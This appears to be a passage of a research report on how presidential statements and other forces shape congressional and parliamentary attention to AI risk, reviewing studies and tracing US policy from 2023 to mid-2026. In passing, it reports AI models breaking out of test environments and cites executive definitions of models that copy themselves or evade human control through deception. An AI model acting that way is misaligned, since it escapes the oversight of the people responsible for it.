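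The coverage of the institute's counts also changes from year to year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) includes series on mentions of AI in legislatures around the world and in congressional committees, while the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections on AI bills, state laws, congressional hearings and federal regulations. Anyone combining the editions into one series has to check that each figure measures the same thing.

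None of these totals measures concern about catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting of House members with very different worries. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness, and Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. John McGuire's worry comes closest to loss of control. He feared that an AI system might override American soldiers and, on moral grounds, stop them from using lethal force, which is roughly the opposite of what most people who warn of catastrophe have in mind.

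Researchers separate concerns about AI by looking for frames. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one aspect, such as jobs, rivalry with China or danger to the public.

### The public, the press and Congress from 2017 to 2019

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) asked whether members of Congress follow the public when they talk about AI, and whether this depends on how AI is framed. He collected public tweets with the hashtag #AI, tweets about AI from members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles that mention artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019.

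Members of Congress rarely tweeted about AI in the years studied. One researcher found accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in that period. Only 291 of them tweeted about AI at all, and 1,477 of the group's roughly 1.1 million tweets, or about 0.13%, were about AI.

Schiff searched each message for words associated with three frames. The innovation frame covers economic growth and business, the competition frame covers rivalry between countries and military uses, and the ethics frame covers social harms and values. A message could fall under more than one frame. The shares below are calculated from his counts.

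| Source | AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's shares are high partly because a text needs only one matching word to count, and an article has many more words than a tweet. The share of congressional AI tweets using the ethics frame rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the share using the competition frame rose from almost zero to about a quarter.

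Schiff's ethics frame covers many concerns besides catastrophe, so its growth doesn't show that fear of catastrophe is growing. His list of ethics words includes "privacy", "bias", "unemployment", "safe", "humanity" and "human control", but not "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". In 2026, after AI models had broken out of their test environments, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking the Speaker for hearings before an incident "leads to a much larger catastrophe". Because the letter mentions safety, Schiff's method would put it in the same ethics frame as a complaint about biased hiring software. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, became more common in the 2020s.

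To study influence, Schiff first used a regression relating one group's weekly tweets or articles to another's in the same week. An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model accounts for trends and for carryover between weeks. When public tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, or 22% above its average. The same increase in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13% more tweets from Congress. In the other direction, a rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2% more from the public.

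Schiff then ran the regression for each frame separately. When the public tweeted more about innovation, Congress's innovation tweets rose by 20%. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) were not statistically significant. He concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on the economic side of AI, but has no special role in drawing attention to ethics.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain than it may sound. The estimated effects are 0.46 extra tweets a week for innovation (p = 0.015) and 0.26 for ethics (p = 0.149), which imply standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.18. The difference between the estimates is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.26 if they are independent, so chance could easily account for it. The public may also influence Congress on ethics in a way that can't be detected from three years of sparse tweets. Schiff himself says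 the public could have some influence here.

Timing is another weak point, because a same-week correlation doesn't show who spoke first. When Schiff reran this regression with delays of one to three weeks, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. His vector autoregression does use the order of events, with two weeks of history each for the public, Congress and the newspaper, all in one model. Earlier public tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and earlier newspaper coverage for 4–5%. The pattern by frame was much the same as before.

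The main problem for studying executive statements is that the executive isn't one of the three series. If the White House announced an AI policy on a Monday, and both the public and Congress tweeted about it by Friday, the regression would wrongly show the public influencing Congress. Schiff also limited the period to a single administration, Trump's first term, to keep the analysis simple, so nobody can use his data to compare a president who warns about AI with one who doesn't.

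The "public" in his study is people who tweet about AI. He expects them to be younger, more educated and more often male than the population, but notes that they are also more likely to contact their representatives.

### Six hearings in the Senate

Tweets are short and members write them for an audience. Hearings give researchers more to interpret because they show legislators asking questions and responding to answers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings totalled 15 hours and included 21 witnesses.

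Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her list of witnesses has 21 names. She labels eight of them only as technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more combined industry with academia or ethics research, and two had formerly worked in the industry. Industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of these five are counted.

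Nobody from the White House or a federal agency testified at these hearings, and the only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke at the hearing on election deepfakes. Any influence the executive had on what senators said there must have come by means other than testimony.

Leach read the transcripts for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared, and found three. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

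Another assumption was that nobody can stop AI's development. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." A count of warnings in Congress can therefore include legislators who take AI's power seriously but consider a pause unrealistic.

The last shared assumption, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build AI that embodies American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to the country. One chief executive warned the senators against copying China's approach. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI reinforcing the Communist Party's values and wanted AI to strengthen open societies.

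Leach thinks industry supplied these assumptions and senators took them up. Her cancer example fits this, but another doesn't. She quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Shared language may come from anywhere, including newspapers and the executive.

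Leach grouped passages by theme but didn't measure how common each theme was, so it is unclear how much of the 15 hours concerned catastrophic risk. She quotes Altman's fear that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause. But one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, and eight of the 21 witnesses testified at these two. The subjects of the other four would naturally lead to discussion of catastrophe. Leach is mainly concerned with present harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage, and someone looking for talk of catastrophe might have picked out different passages.

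### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given from January 2023 to April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia. They searched for AI terms in many languages and found 19,411 candidate speeches. A language model then identified the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and recorded whether each presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response it proposed. The model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

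AI took up 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose too, from 18% to 34%. The kinds of party differed little in how much they talked about AI and work, but a great deal in what they said:

| Party family | Speeches presenting AI as a threat to work | Speeches presenting it as an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third |
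| Social democratic | Similar to opportunity | Similar to threat |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | About a third | 80–86% |

The percentages are for speeches that took a clear view, and can add up to more than 100% because a speech could express both views. Greens also leaned towards seeing AI as a threat, though less strongly than the radical left. Across all parties, 55% of the proposed responses were to promote and invest in AI, 22% to regulate or restrict it, 21% to train people, and only 2% to compensate those who lose out.

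Conservative parties in many countries talk about AI and work mainly as an opportunity, even without Trump as their leader, which complicates the claim that leaders create partisan divisions over AI. Some of the enthusiasm for AI among congressional Republicans would therefore probably exist whatever he said. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among American state legislators in 2021, who divided over AI where it touched on older disagreements.

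However, similar parties in different countries could divide in similar ways even if their members repeat their leaders' views, because leaders who share an ideology may agree with each other. The figures are also averages for each party family, so a forceful leader could move one party well away from the average. To separate a leader's influence from ideology, researchers would have to follow a party through a change of leader or a change in what the leader says.

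Chueri and Törnberg's comparison of governing and opposition parties is the most relevant result for executive influence. After allowing for party family, country and year, governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and favour investment, while opposition parties were more likely to present it as a threat and favour regulation. Members of a governing party may be following ministers, or they may feel responsible for economic growth themselves. The party may also have been keener on AI than its counterparts abroad before it won office. Chueri and Törnberg say their comparison can't identify the effect of entering government.

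Britain could be a better test, because Labour moved from opposition to government in July 2024, in the middle of the period. If the same Labour members became more optimistic about AI soon after the election, while other parties' members didn't, taking office would be a likely reason. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the effect of ministers' statements from the other effects of being in power.

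All these results concern jobs, which have divided left and right for more than a century. In speeches that described a threat, 53% of the content was about losing jobs or income. Even the proposals for regulation were most often about copyright and protecting creative work. A party that favours business might still be quite concerned about losing control of AI, since a catastrophe would harm employers as well as workers. The speeches also come from full sittings of parliament, so they show little about what committees were doing.

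If a president dismisses AI risk, his party might describe the risk differently but mention AI just as often, so a count of mentions would miss the effect.

### Who takes up AI first

If newspapers or academics raise an AI issue before politicians do, an executive statement may be a late response to a debate that would have reached the legislature anyway. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers. The researchers searched for pieces on AI from 2000 to October 2023 and kept the 74 that were really about it.

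Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, companies 15 and politicians 14. Eleven pieces were about long-term risk, which the researchers defined as hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Academics wrote eight of these, and people from industry, some working with academics, wrote the other three. Politicians wrote none, and most of their pieces didn't make an argument about risk of any kind. The numbers are small, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven.

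Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics are leading the Swedish debate. They show that academics wrote more, but don't test whether politicians later took up the same arguments. Opinion pages also favour specialists, and a minister who wants to change AI policy has other ways to do it. They describe the Swedish parliament as fairly quiet on AI, with the European Union leading on regulation.

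The order in which politicians, the press and the public take up a topic may differ between issues and countries. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Sören Holmberg's finding that Swedish voters followed party politicians on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. In Schiff's data, Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the *New York Times* wrote more about it, which doesn't show which came first. Researchers therefore have to check the dates each time rather than assume that the press comes first.

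### Counting statements about extinction

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to be the closest thing to a count of what members of Congress say about the most extreme AI risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The post used one language model to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, then a second to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

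Few members had made statements that took AGI seriously, and those who had were not concentrated on either side of politics. The author calls the exercise subjective and noisy, and warns that politicians often change their minds. Each member gets a single score, so the results can't show whether anyone's view changed after a president spoke.

The parties differed over legislation. In September 2026 the reporter Courtney Rozen wrote that Democrats were leading the calls for new AI rules, with a smaller number of Republicans joining them.

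A better count would classify individual speeches and keep their dates. Chueri and Törnberg's 19,411 candidate speeches would be a good place to start, since they already include speeches from the House of Commons and the US House of Representatives. But even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare category. If 200 of 20,000 speeches on AI were about catastrophic risk, a language model that found them all but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would add 198 false cases, almost half of the final count. People would have to read the flagged speeches to remove these errors.

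Bruinsma and colleagues found that the language model Gemma classified risk unreliably in their Swedish articles. Newer models do better, at least on the topic of jobs, where Chueri and Törnberg checked them against human coders. Researchers would still have to test them on catastrophic risk.

The classification also has to record what the speaker thinks of the risk. A search for "extinction" would find a senator who fears it, one who mocks the idea and one who quotes the president to attack him. All three mention catastrophic risk, but only the first clearly warns of it.

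### Matching counts to dated statements

Researchers could use dated speeches classified in this way to compare what legislators said before and after an executive statement. They should choose the statements before looking at the speeches, to avoid picking only those that seem to have influenced legislators. They should also record whether each statement was a warning or a reassurance, and whether it expressed a new position.

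The analysis also needs dates for other events. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that people familiar with the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune said a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for their AI safety bill. They said this on 10 September 2026, four days before Trump's "HOAX" post.

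The table below has invented numbers for three episodes. Each pair of figures gives the number of speeches in the four weeks before the episode and the four weeks after it. The last two columns count only speeches that treat catastrophic risk as real.

| Episode | All AI speeches | Risk speeches by the president's party | Risk speeches by the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The president plays down the risk in a quiet month | 60 → 62 | 10 → 5 | 10 → 15 |
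| B: A serious AI incident occurs and the president says nothing | 60 → 96 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 20 |
| C: A similar incident occurs and the president plays down the risk | 60 → 100 | 10 → 12 | 10 → 28 |

The president's statement in episode C may have prevented eight speeches by his own party. The party's speeches rose from 10 to 12 in that episode, but they rose to 20 in episode B, after a similar incident without a statement. A researcher who looked only at episode C might conclude that the statement had slightly increased the party's concern. The opposition gave eight more speeches in episode C than in episode B, so the total number of speeches on catastrophic risk was 40 in both. The party mechanism predicts these offsetting effects, and a researcher who didn't separate the parties would miss them.

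Four weeks may be long enough for speeches, but hearings and bills need more time. A longer window makes it more likely that something else will happen in the meantime.

One pair of episodes would also be weak evidence. If speeches occurred independently at random, the gap of eight speeches in the president's party would have a standard error of about seven. Researchers would need roughly seven pairs like B and C to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and more in practice, because members' speeches tend to cluster.

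Presidents also choose when to speak, which is a harder problem. A president may ignore an incident that Congress is already forgetting and respond to one that is alarming his own party. Episodes B and C would then differ in more than the statement, even if the incidents were equally serious. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing incidents that similar numbers of members had discussed before the president did, or by using statements whose timing he didn't choose, such as answers to unexpected questions from reporters.

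## Case report: the US Congress from January 2023 to June 2026

Joe Biden's administration treated catastrophic AI risk as a serious problem, and Donald Trump's mostly played it down. Congress passed no broad law on frontier models under either president. Biden's warnings were evidently not enough to produce such a law, so Trump's dismissal of the danger can't be the only reason none exists. The two presidents' statements may still have changed which AI questions committees took up and which members were willing to sponsor bills.

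The comparison is rough. Republicans controlled the House throughout, but Democrats held the Senate until January 2025, so Biden faced a divided Congress in his last two years, while Trump's party controlled both chambers. AI models were also far more capable in 2026 than in 2023.

### Warnings under Biden

In 2023 the Senate started work on AI before the president asked it to.

| Date | Executive | Congress |
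|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announces work on a framework for AI rules |
| May 2023 | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the heads of four AI companies | A Judiciary subcommittee opens its hearings on AI oversight |
| June 2023 | | Schumer presents his plan and announces the AI Insight Forums |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | |
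| September to December 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (30 October) | Schumer hosts nine forums |
| February 2024 | | House leaders of both parties create an AI task force |
| May 2024 | | Schumer and three colleagues publish the Senate roadmap |
| December 2024 | | The House task force publishes its report |

Both branches were reacting to the same events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. An open letter that March called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senators heard these warnings directly, so Biden can't have been their only source.

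The White House addressed catastrophic risk in both the July commitments and Executive Order 14110. The commitments included testing models for the ability to copy themselves and to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the order, Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share safety test results. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

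Schumer's forums were closed meetings at which senators heard from company heads, researchers and campaigners. One in December 2023 covered "doomsday scenarios", which he had included in his list of topics in June. Because that list came before Biden's order, the order probably did not bring catastrophic risk to the Senate's attention.

The roadmap, which Schumer wrote with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, made much firmer recommendations on funding than on catastrophic risk. The four senators wanted non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year. To address catastrophic risk, they encouraged committees to work out when the government should require companies to have a model evaluated before release, but they did not propose such a requirement themselves. The House task force made 89 recommendations, but its report had no chapter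 on catastrophic risk. Its members favoured gradual regulation by existing agencies.

There are several plausible reasons why no broad statute followed. The most basic is that Biden hardly asked for one. He mostly asked Congress for a privacy law. In his March 2024 State of the Union address, he gave AI a couple of sentences and asked for a ban on AI voice impersonation. His approval rating was around 40%. Lovett and colleagues' results for earlier presidents suggest that, at that level, even a longer passage would have had no detectable effect on hearings.

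Schumer also chose a slow method. With the roadmap, he handed the subject back to the committees less than six months before an election. That July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the government's new AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the bill never got a floor vote.

Conflict between the parties also grew. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise. This fits Lee's finding that presidents divide the parties on the issues they champion. But the parties disagreed more about the order than about the danger of AI, and two Republican senators asked for more legislation on catastrophic risk than Biden did. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber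 and nuclear threats.

The order may also have reduced the pressure for a law. A senator who worried about dangerous models in late 2023 could see that the executive was already collecting test results. If so, an executive that takes a risk seriously may lead Congress to do less about it. Congress could only find out how fragile this arrangement was when a new president, Donald Trump, revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

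### A different message in 2025

Vance told the Paris summit three weeks later that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was less dismissive. Alongside deregulation and data centres, it included evaluating frontier models for national security risks and funding research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Overall, the administration held that catastrophic risk deserved some technical work but no new rules.

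Two committees held hearings on the plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) records the first, on 10 September, which fifteen senators attended. A House science subcommittee held the second in January 2026. So an executive document can become the subject of a hearing, at least when the executive sends someone to explain it. But committees routinely question officials about their plans, and a hearing on the president's AI strategy does not necessarily displace one on catastrophic risk.

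Ted Cruz, the Commerce chair, used the September hearing to launch his own AI plan. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes it as a "light-touch" approach that could preempt state rules. Cruz had attacked Biden's approach to AI as overregulation in 2024, before Trump's return, so the plan may reflect more than the deference to the president that the headline suggests. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Action Plan's call for a regulatory sandbox echoed an earlier idea of Cruz's, which would mean that he influenced the administration. The dates don't contradict this claim, although a senator's press office has an incentive to make it.

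Cruz's public reason was competition between nations. In remarks quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said "AI is coming whether you like it or not", so the question was which nation would win the race. The administration gives the same reason. Cruz may have taken it from the White House, or both may have taken it from the companies and think tanks that had been making the argument for years.

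### The moratorium on state laws

The first real test of the administration's influence was over state AI regulation. Cruz suggested a pause at a hearing in May 2025, WPLN reported. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie, added a ten-year moratorium to the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts, and the House passed the bill by a single vote.

It is less clear what the White House had asked for. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names two White House supporters of the moratorium, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, later described it as Trump's own attempt to deter the states. Yet according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after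 complaints from states*, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, called its removal a win for "President Trump's one, big beautiful bill". She is unlikely to have said this if he had personally demanded the moratorium. Most likely, his advisers wanted it but he cared more about the tax bill.

Republican senators who objected gave two main reasons, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked a clause that put popular broadband grants at risk. Most Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium. More than 260 state lawmakers had also written to oppose it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene denounced a provision she said she hadn't noticed. These objections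 concern consumer protection, money and the rights of states, so the Republicans who raised them could have voted the same way even if they agreed with Vance about catastrophic risk.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, a margin that overstates the opposition because even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was lost. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed on a shorter, weaker version, but she then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, took her move as the sign that the compromise had failed.

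The close vote on the whole budget bill helps explain why a few dissenters had so much power. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. If Republican leaders had lost one more senator over AI, it would have failed. When the margin is that thin, a president's party may follow him on most things and still not back him on a provision that two or three members care about.

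### A second attempt, then an order

The next time, Trump made his position clear, posting on 18 November 2025 that Congress should put a single federal AI standard in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Negotiators left the standard out of the defence bill after resistance in both parties.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The administration justified it by saying that state laws were creating an inconsistent and costly compliance regime (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order included threats against the states and also assigned Sacks and Kratsios to write recommendations for Congress.

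The order of events is evidence against the idea that Congress was taking direction from the White House. In July 2025 Congress rejected a measure the president's advisers wanted, and by December it had declined a request from the president himself. He turned to an executive order after failing to get a statute. His request was firmer than his advisers' but did no better. However, the defence bill gave opponents a different set of members to persuade, and a party leader who has already lost once on an issue may find the second attempt harder for that reason alone.

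Kratsios appeared before the House science subcommittee on 14 January 2026. He told members that a patchwork of state rules helps "deep-pocketed" technology companies, which can afford to comply, and hurts smaller ones (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's Republican chair, pressed him about guardrails and what the administration wanted from Congress, but got few details, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

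Obernolte had led the House task force while Biden was president, and his position was still close to the task force's. He wanted Congress to define what the federal government would regulate and leave other areas to the states. He told Kratsios that Congress had to do its job. If he had wanted only to stop state laws, he could have settled for the executive order. He was now a chair in the president's party asking the executive for a legislative position, which suggests that he took its view seriously, but he had formed his own view first.

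### The framework of March 2026

The White House published its four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 20 March 2026. One of its 27 main recommendations mentions frontier models. It calls for Congress to make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models and that they plan for "potential concerns" in consultation with developers. The framework contains no request for tests before release, published safety plans or incident reports. Kim and O'Brien noted that it does not address out-of-control AI agents.

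Two other recommendations may matter more for catastrophic risk than this gap. The White House asked Congress to create no new federal body to write AI rules and to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called an "inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and security implications. California already required developers to file information about catastrophic risks from their models. A Congress that followed the framework exactly would have removed rules like California's without comparable replacements.

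The administration presented this as a question of trust and competitiveness. In *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House acknowledged that some Americans feel uncertain about their children's wellbeing or their electricity bills, and argued that conflicting state laws would hurt the country in the AI race. A few days later, Kratsios said that innovators needed certainty, "something that only Congress can provide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026).

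The same day, Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairs of the House Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science committees called the framework a roadmap and promised to work with Democrats on it. Their statement, in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), mentions beating China, certainty for innovators and children's safety online, but not catastrophe. Five people rarely agree on a text within hours, so they had probably seen or discussed the framework beforehand.

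This is a very clear example of public deference, but at least two of the chairs with primary jurisdiction over AI bills already agreed with the White House. Guthrie's committee had written the ten-year moratorium ten months earlier. Cruz had proposed the moratorium's basic idea and published his light-touch plan six months earlier. The framework is therefore weak evidence that the White House persuaded either man. It could still have affected how they used their committees' time, since a chair benefits from working on a bill the president has promised to sign.

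Data centres may be an example. E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* reported that data centre bills had seemed unlikely to get serious consideration, but that the roadmap and the leaders' pledge might change that. Members also had another reason to act, because voters were already angry about electricity prices. But if the framework did move anything up the agenda, it was a subject the White House had listed.

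Some Democrats were prepared to negotiate. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said she was committed to a federal standard under which AI "will not endanger our national security" (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). Gottheimer, also a Democrat, complained that the White House framework lacked protections "around AI models and agent safety" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*, 2026). His complaint is a small example of the opposition taking up an issue the president had left out.

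Blackburn had released a competing draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, before the framework came out. Kim and O'Brien reported that she called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that her bill would preempt state laws only where they conflict with its own provisions, and would make providers of high-risk systems undergo audits for political bias. A count of Republicans who publicly praised the framework would include her as a supporter, although her bill would leave the states with much more power than the framework would.

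By the end of June, neither chamber had passed a version of the framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) had described passage as unlikely in April, because Congress was busy with the Iran war and government funding and the midterm elections were shortening its calendar. These are reasons to expect little legislation on any subject. The most detailed response, the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would require much more of frontier developers than the framework would.

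### Hawley and the limits of dissent

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, never adopted the administration's view. In September 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing for advanced AI. In September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech in Paris, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to King & Spalding's summary, the bill would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems and would require developers to take part. The framework contained neither provision.

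He therefore kept speaking out after Trump returned to office, and his position was the same under both presidents. This is evidence against the idea that a party cue on AI moves all Republicans. But a senator who has spent two years building a reputation as a critic of technology companies has more to lose by changing his position than by disagreeing with the White House, so his case is little evidence about less committed members, whom a cue would be expected to move.

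His bill made little progress either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year after its introduction, he and Blumenthal were still pressing Senate leaders to hold a vote. Most bills never get a vote, so it is fairer to compare this one with another of Hawley's AI bills, the GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved that bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), and it was on the Senate's calendar in May.

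The two bills have the same lead sponsor and belong to the same Congress, but one deals with child safety, the first item in the White House's framework, and the other with a danger that the framework leaves out. This is consistent with the executive steering Republicans towards some AI issues and away from others, but also with child safety being more popular, which it surely is. Parents whose children had died after online harms had campaigned against the moratorium in 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal also both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which gave them an advantage there that they would lack before Cruz's committee. The comparison is suggestive, but two bills from one senator are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

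### After Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. The administration's tone changed within days.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, called in the chief executives of the largest banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying on television that officials were "taking every step we can to make sure that everybody is safe". On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, even though the Pentagon was still in a legal fight with his company. When reporters asked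 Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

Executive officials disagreed about AI policy, so a Republican in Congress looking to them for guidance could have found support for either side. On 10 April White House officials were reportedly calling Republican lawmakers in Missouri and Tennessee to get them to scale back state bills on AI safety, transparency and child protection (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 20 April 2026). In May Bessent was privately alarmed by how slowly the administration was moving, and *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over jurisdiction between him and the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

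By early May the White House was drafting an order under which companies could give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, telling reporters he didn't "want to do anything to get in the way" of the American lead over China. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) cites a report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had opposed the order. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

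The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days and kept participation voluntary. One clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The administration gave two reasons that are in tension: advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and the government refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The administration was concerned about cyberattacks, and the order does not mention loss of human control.

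If executive statements work by changing legislators' beliefs, warnings from pro-industry officials such as Bessent and Hassett should have had a strong effect on Congress. Congress did react, but mostly by urging the executive branch to do more. Axios reported that 32 House members from both parties wrote to Cairncross demanding that the administration act immediately on AI models that find software flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

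The best candidate for a committee changing its plans is a hearing on 4 June, at which a House Homeland Security subcommittee examined what frontier models mean for cybersecurity (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But the subject was not new to lawmakers, who had heard from Anthropic and Google about AI cyber threats before Mythos appeared (Axios, *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*). Part of the hearing was also about Chinese models, which one speaker warned would become the foundation of the world's digital economy if there were no American alternatives (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

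Other committees largely continued their existing work. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists House Republicans' privacy bills, which Guthrie backed, and a group of chip-export bills that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved by wide margins, such as 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act. The chairs of the China and Homeland Security committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In May the Financial Services Committee approved two AI bills about finance. None of this was obviously a response to Mythos, though two months may be too short to judge.

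Even where members did respond, it is hard to tell what they were responding to. Mythos itself was alarming, and Anthropic publicised its abilities, so a member who read the company's account could have been worried without any prompting from Bessent.

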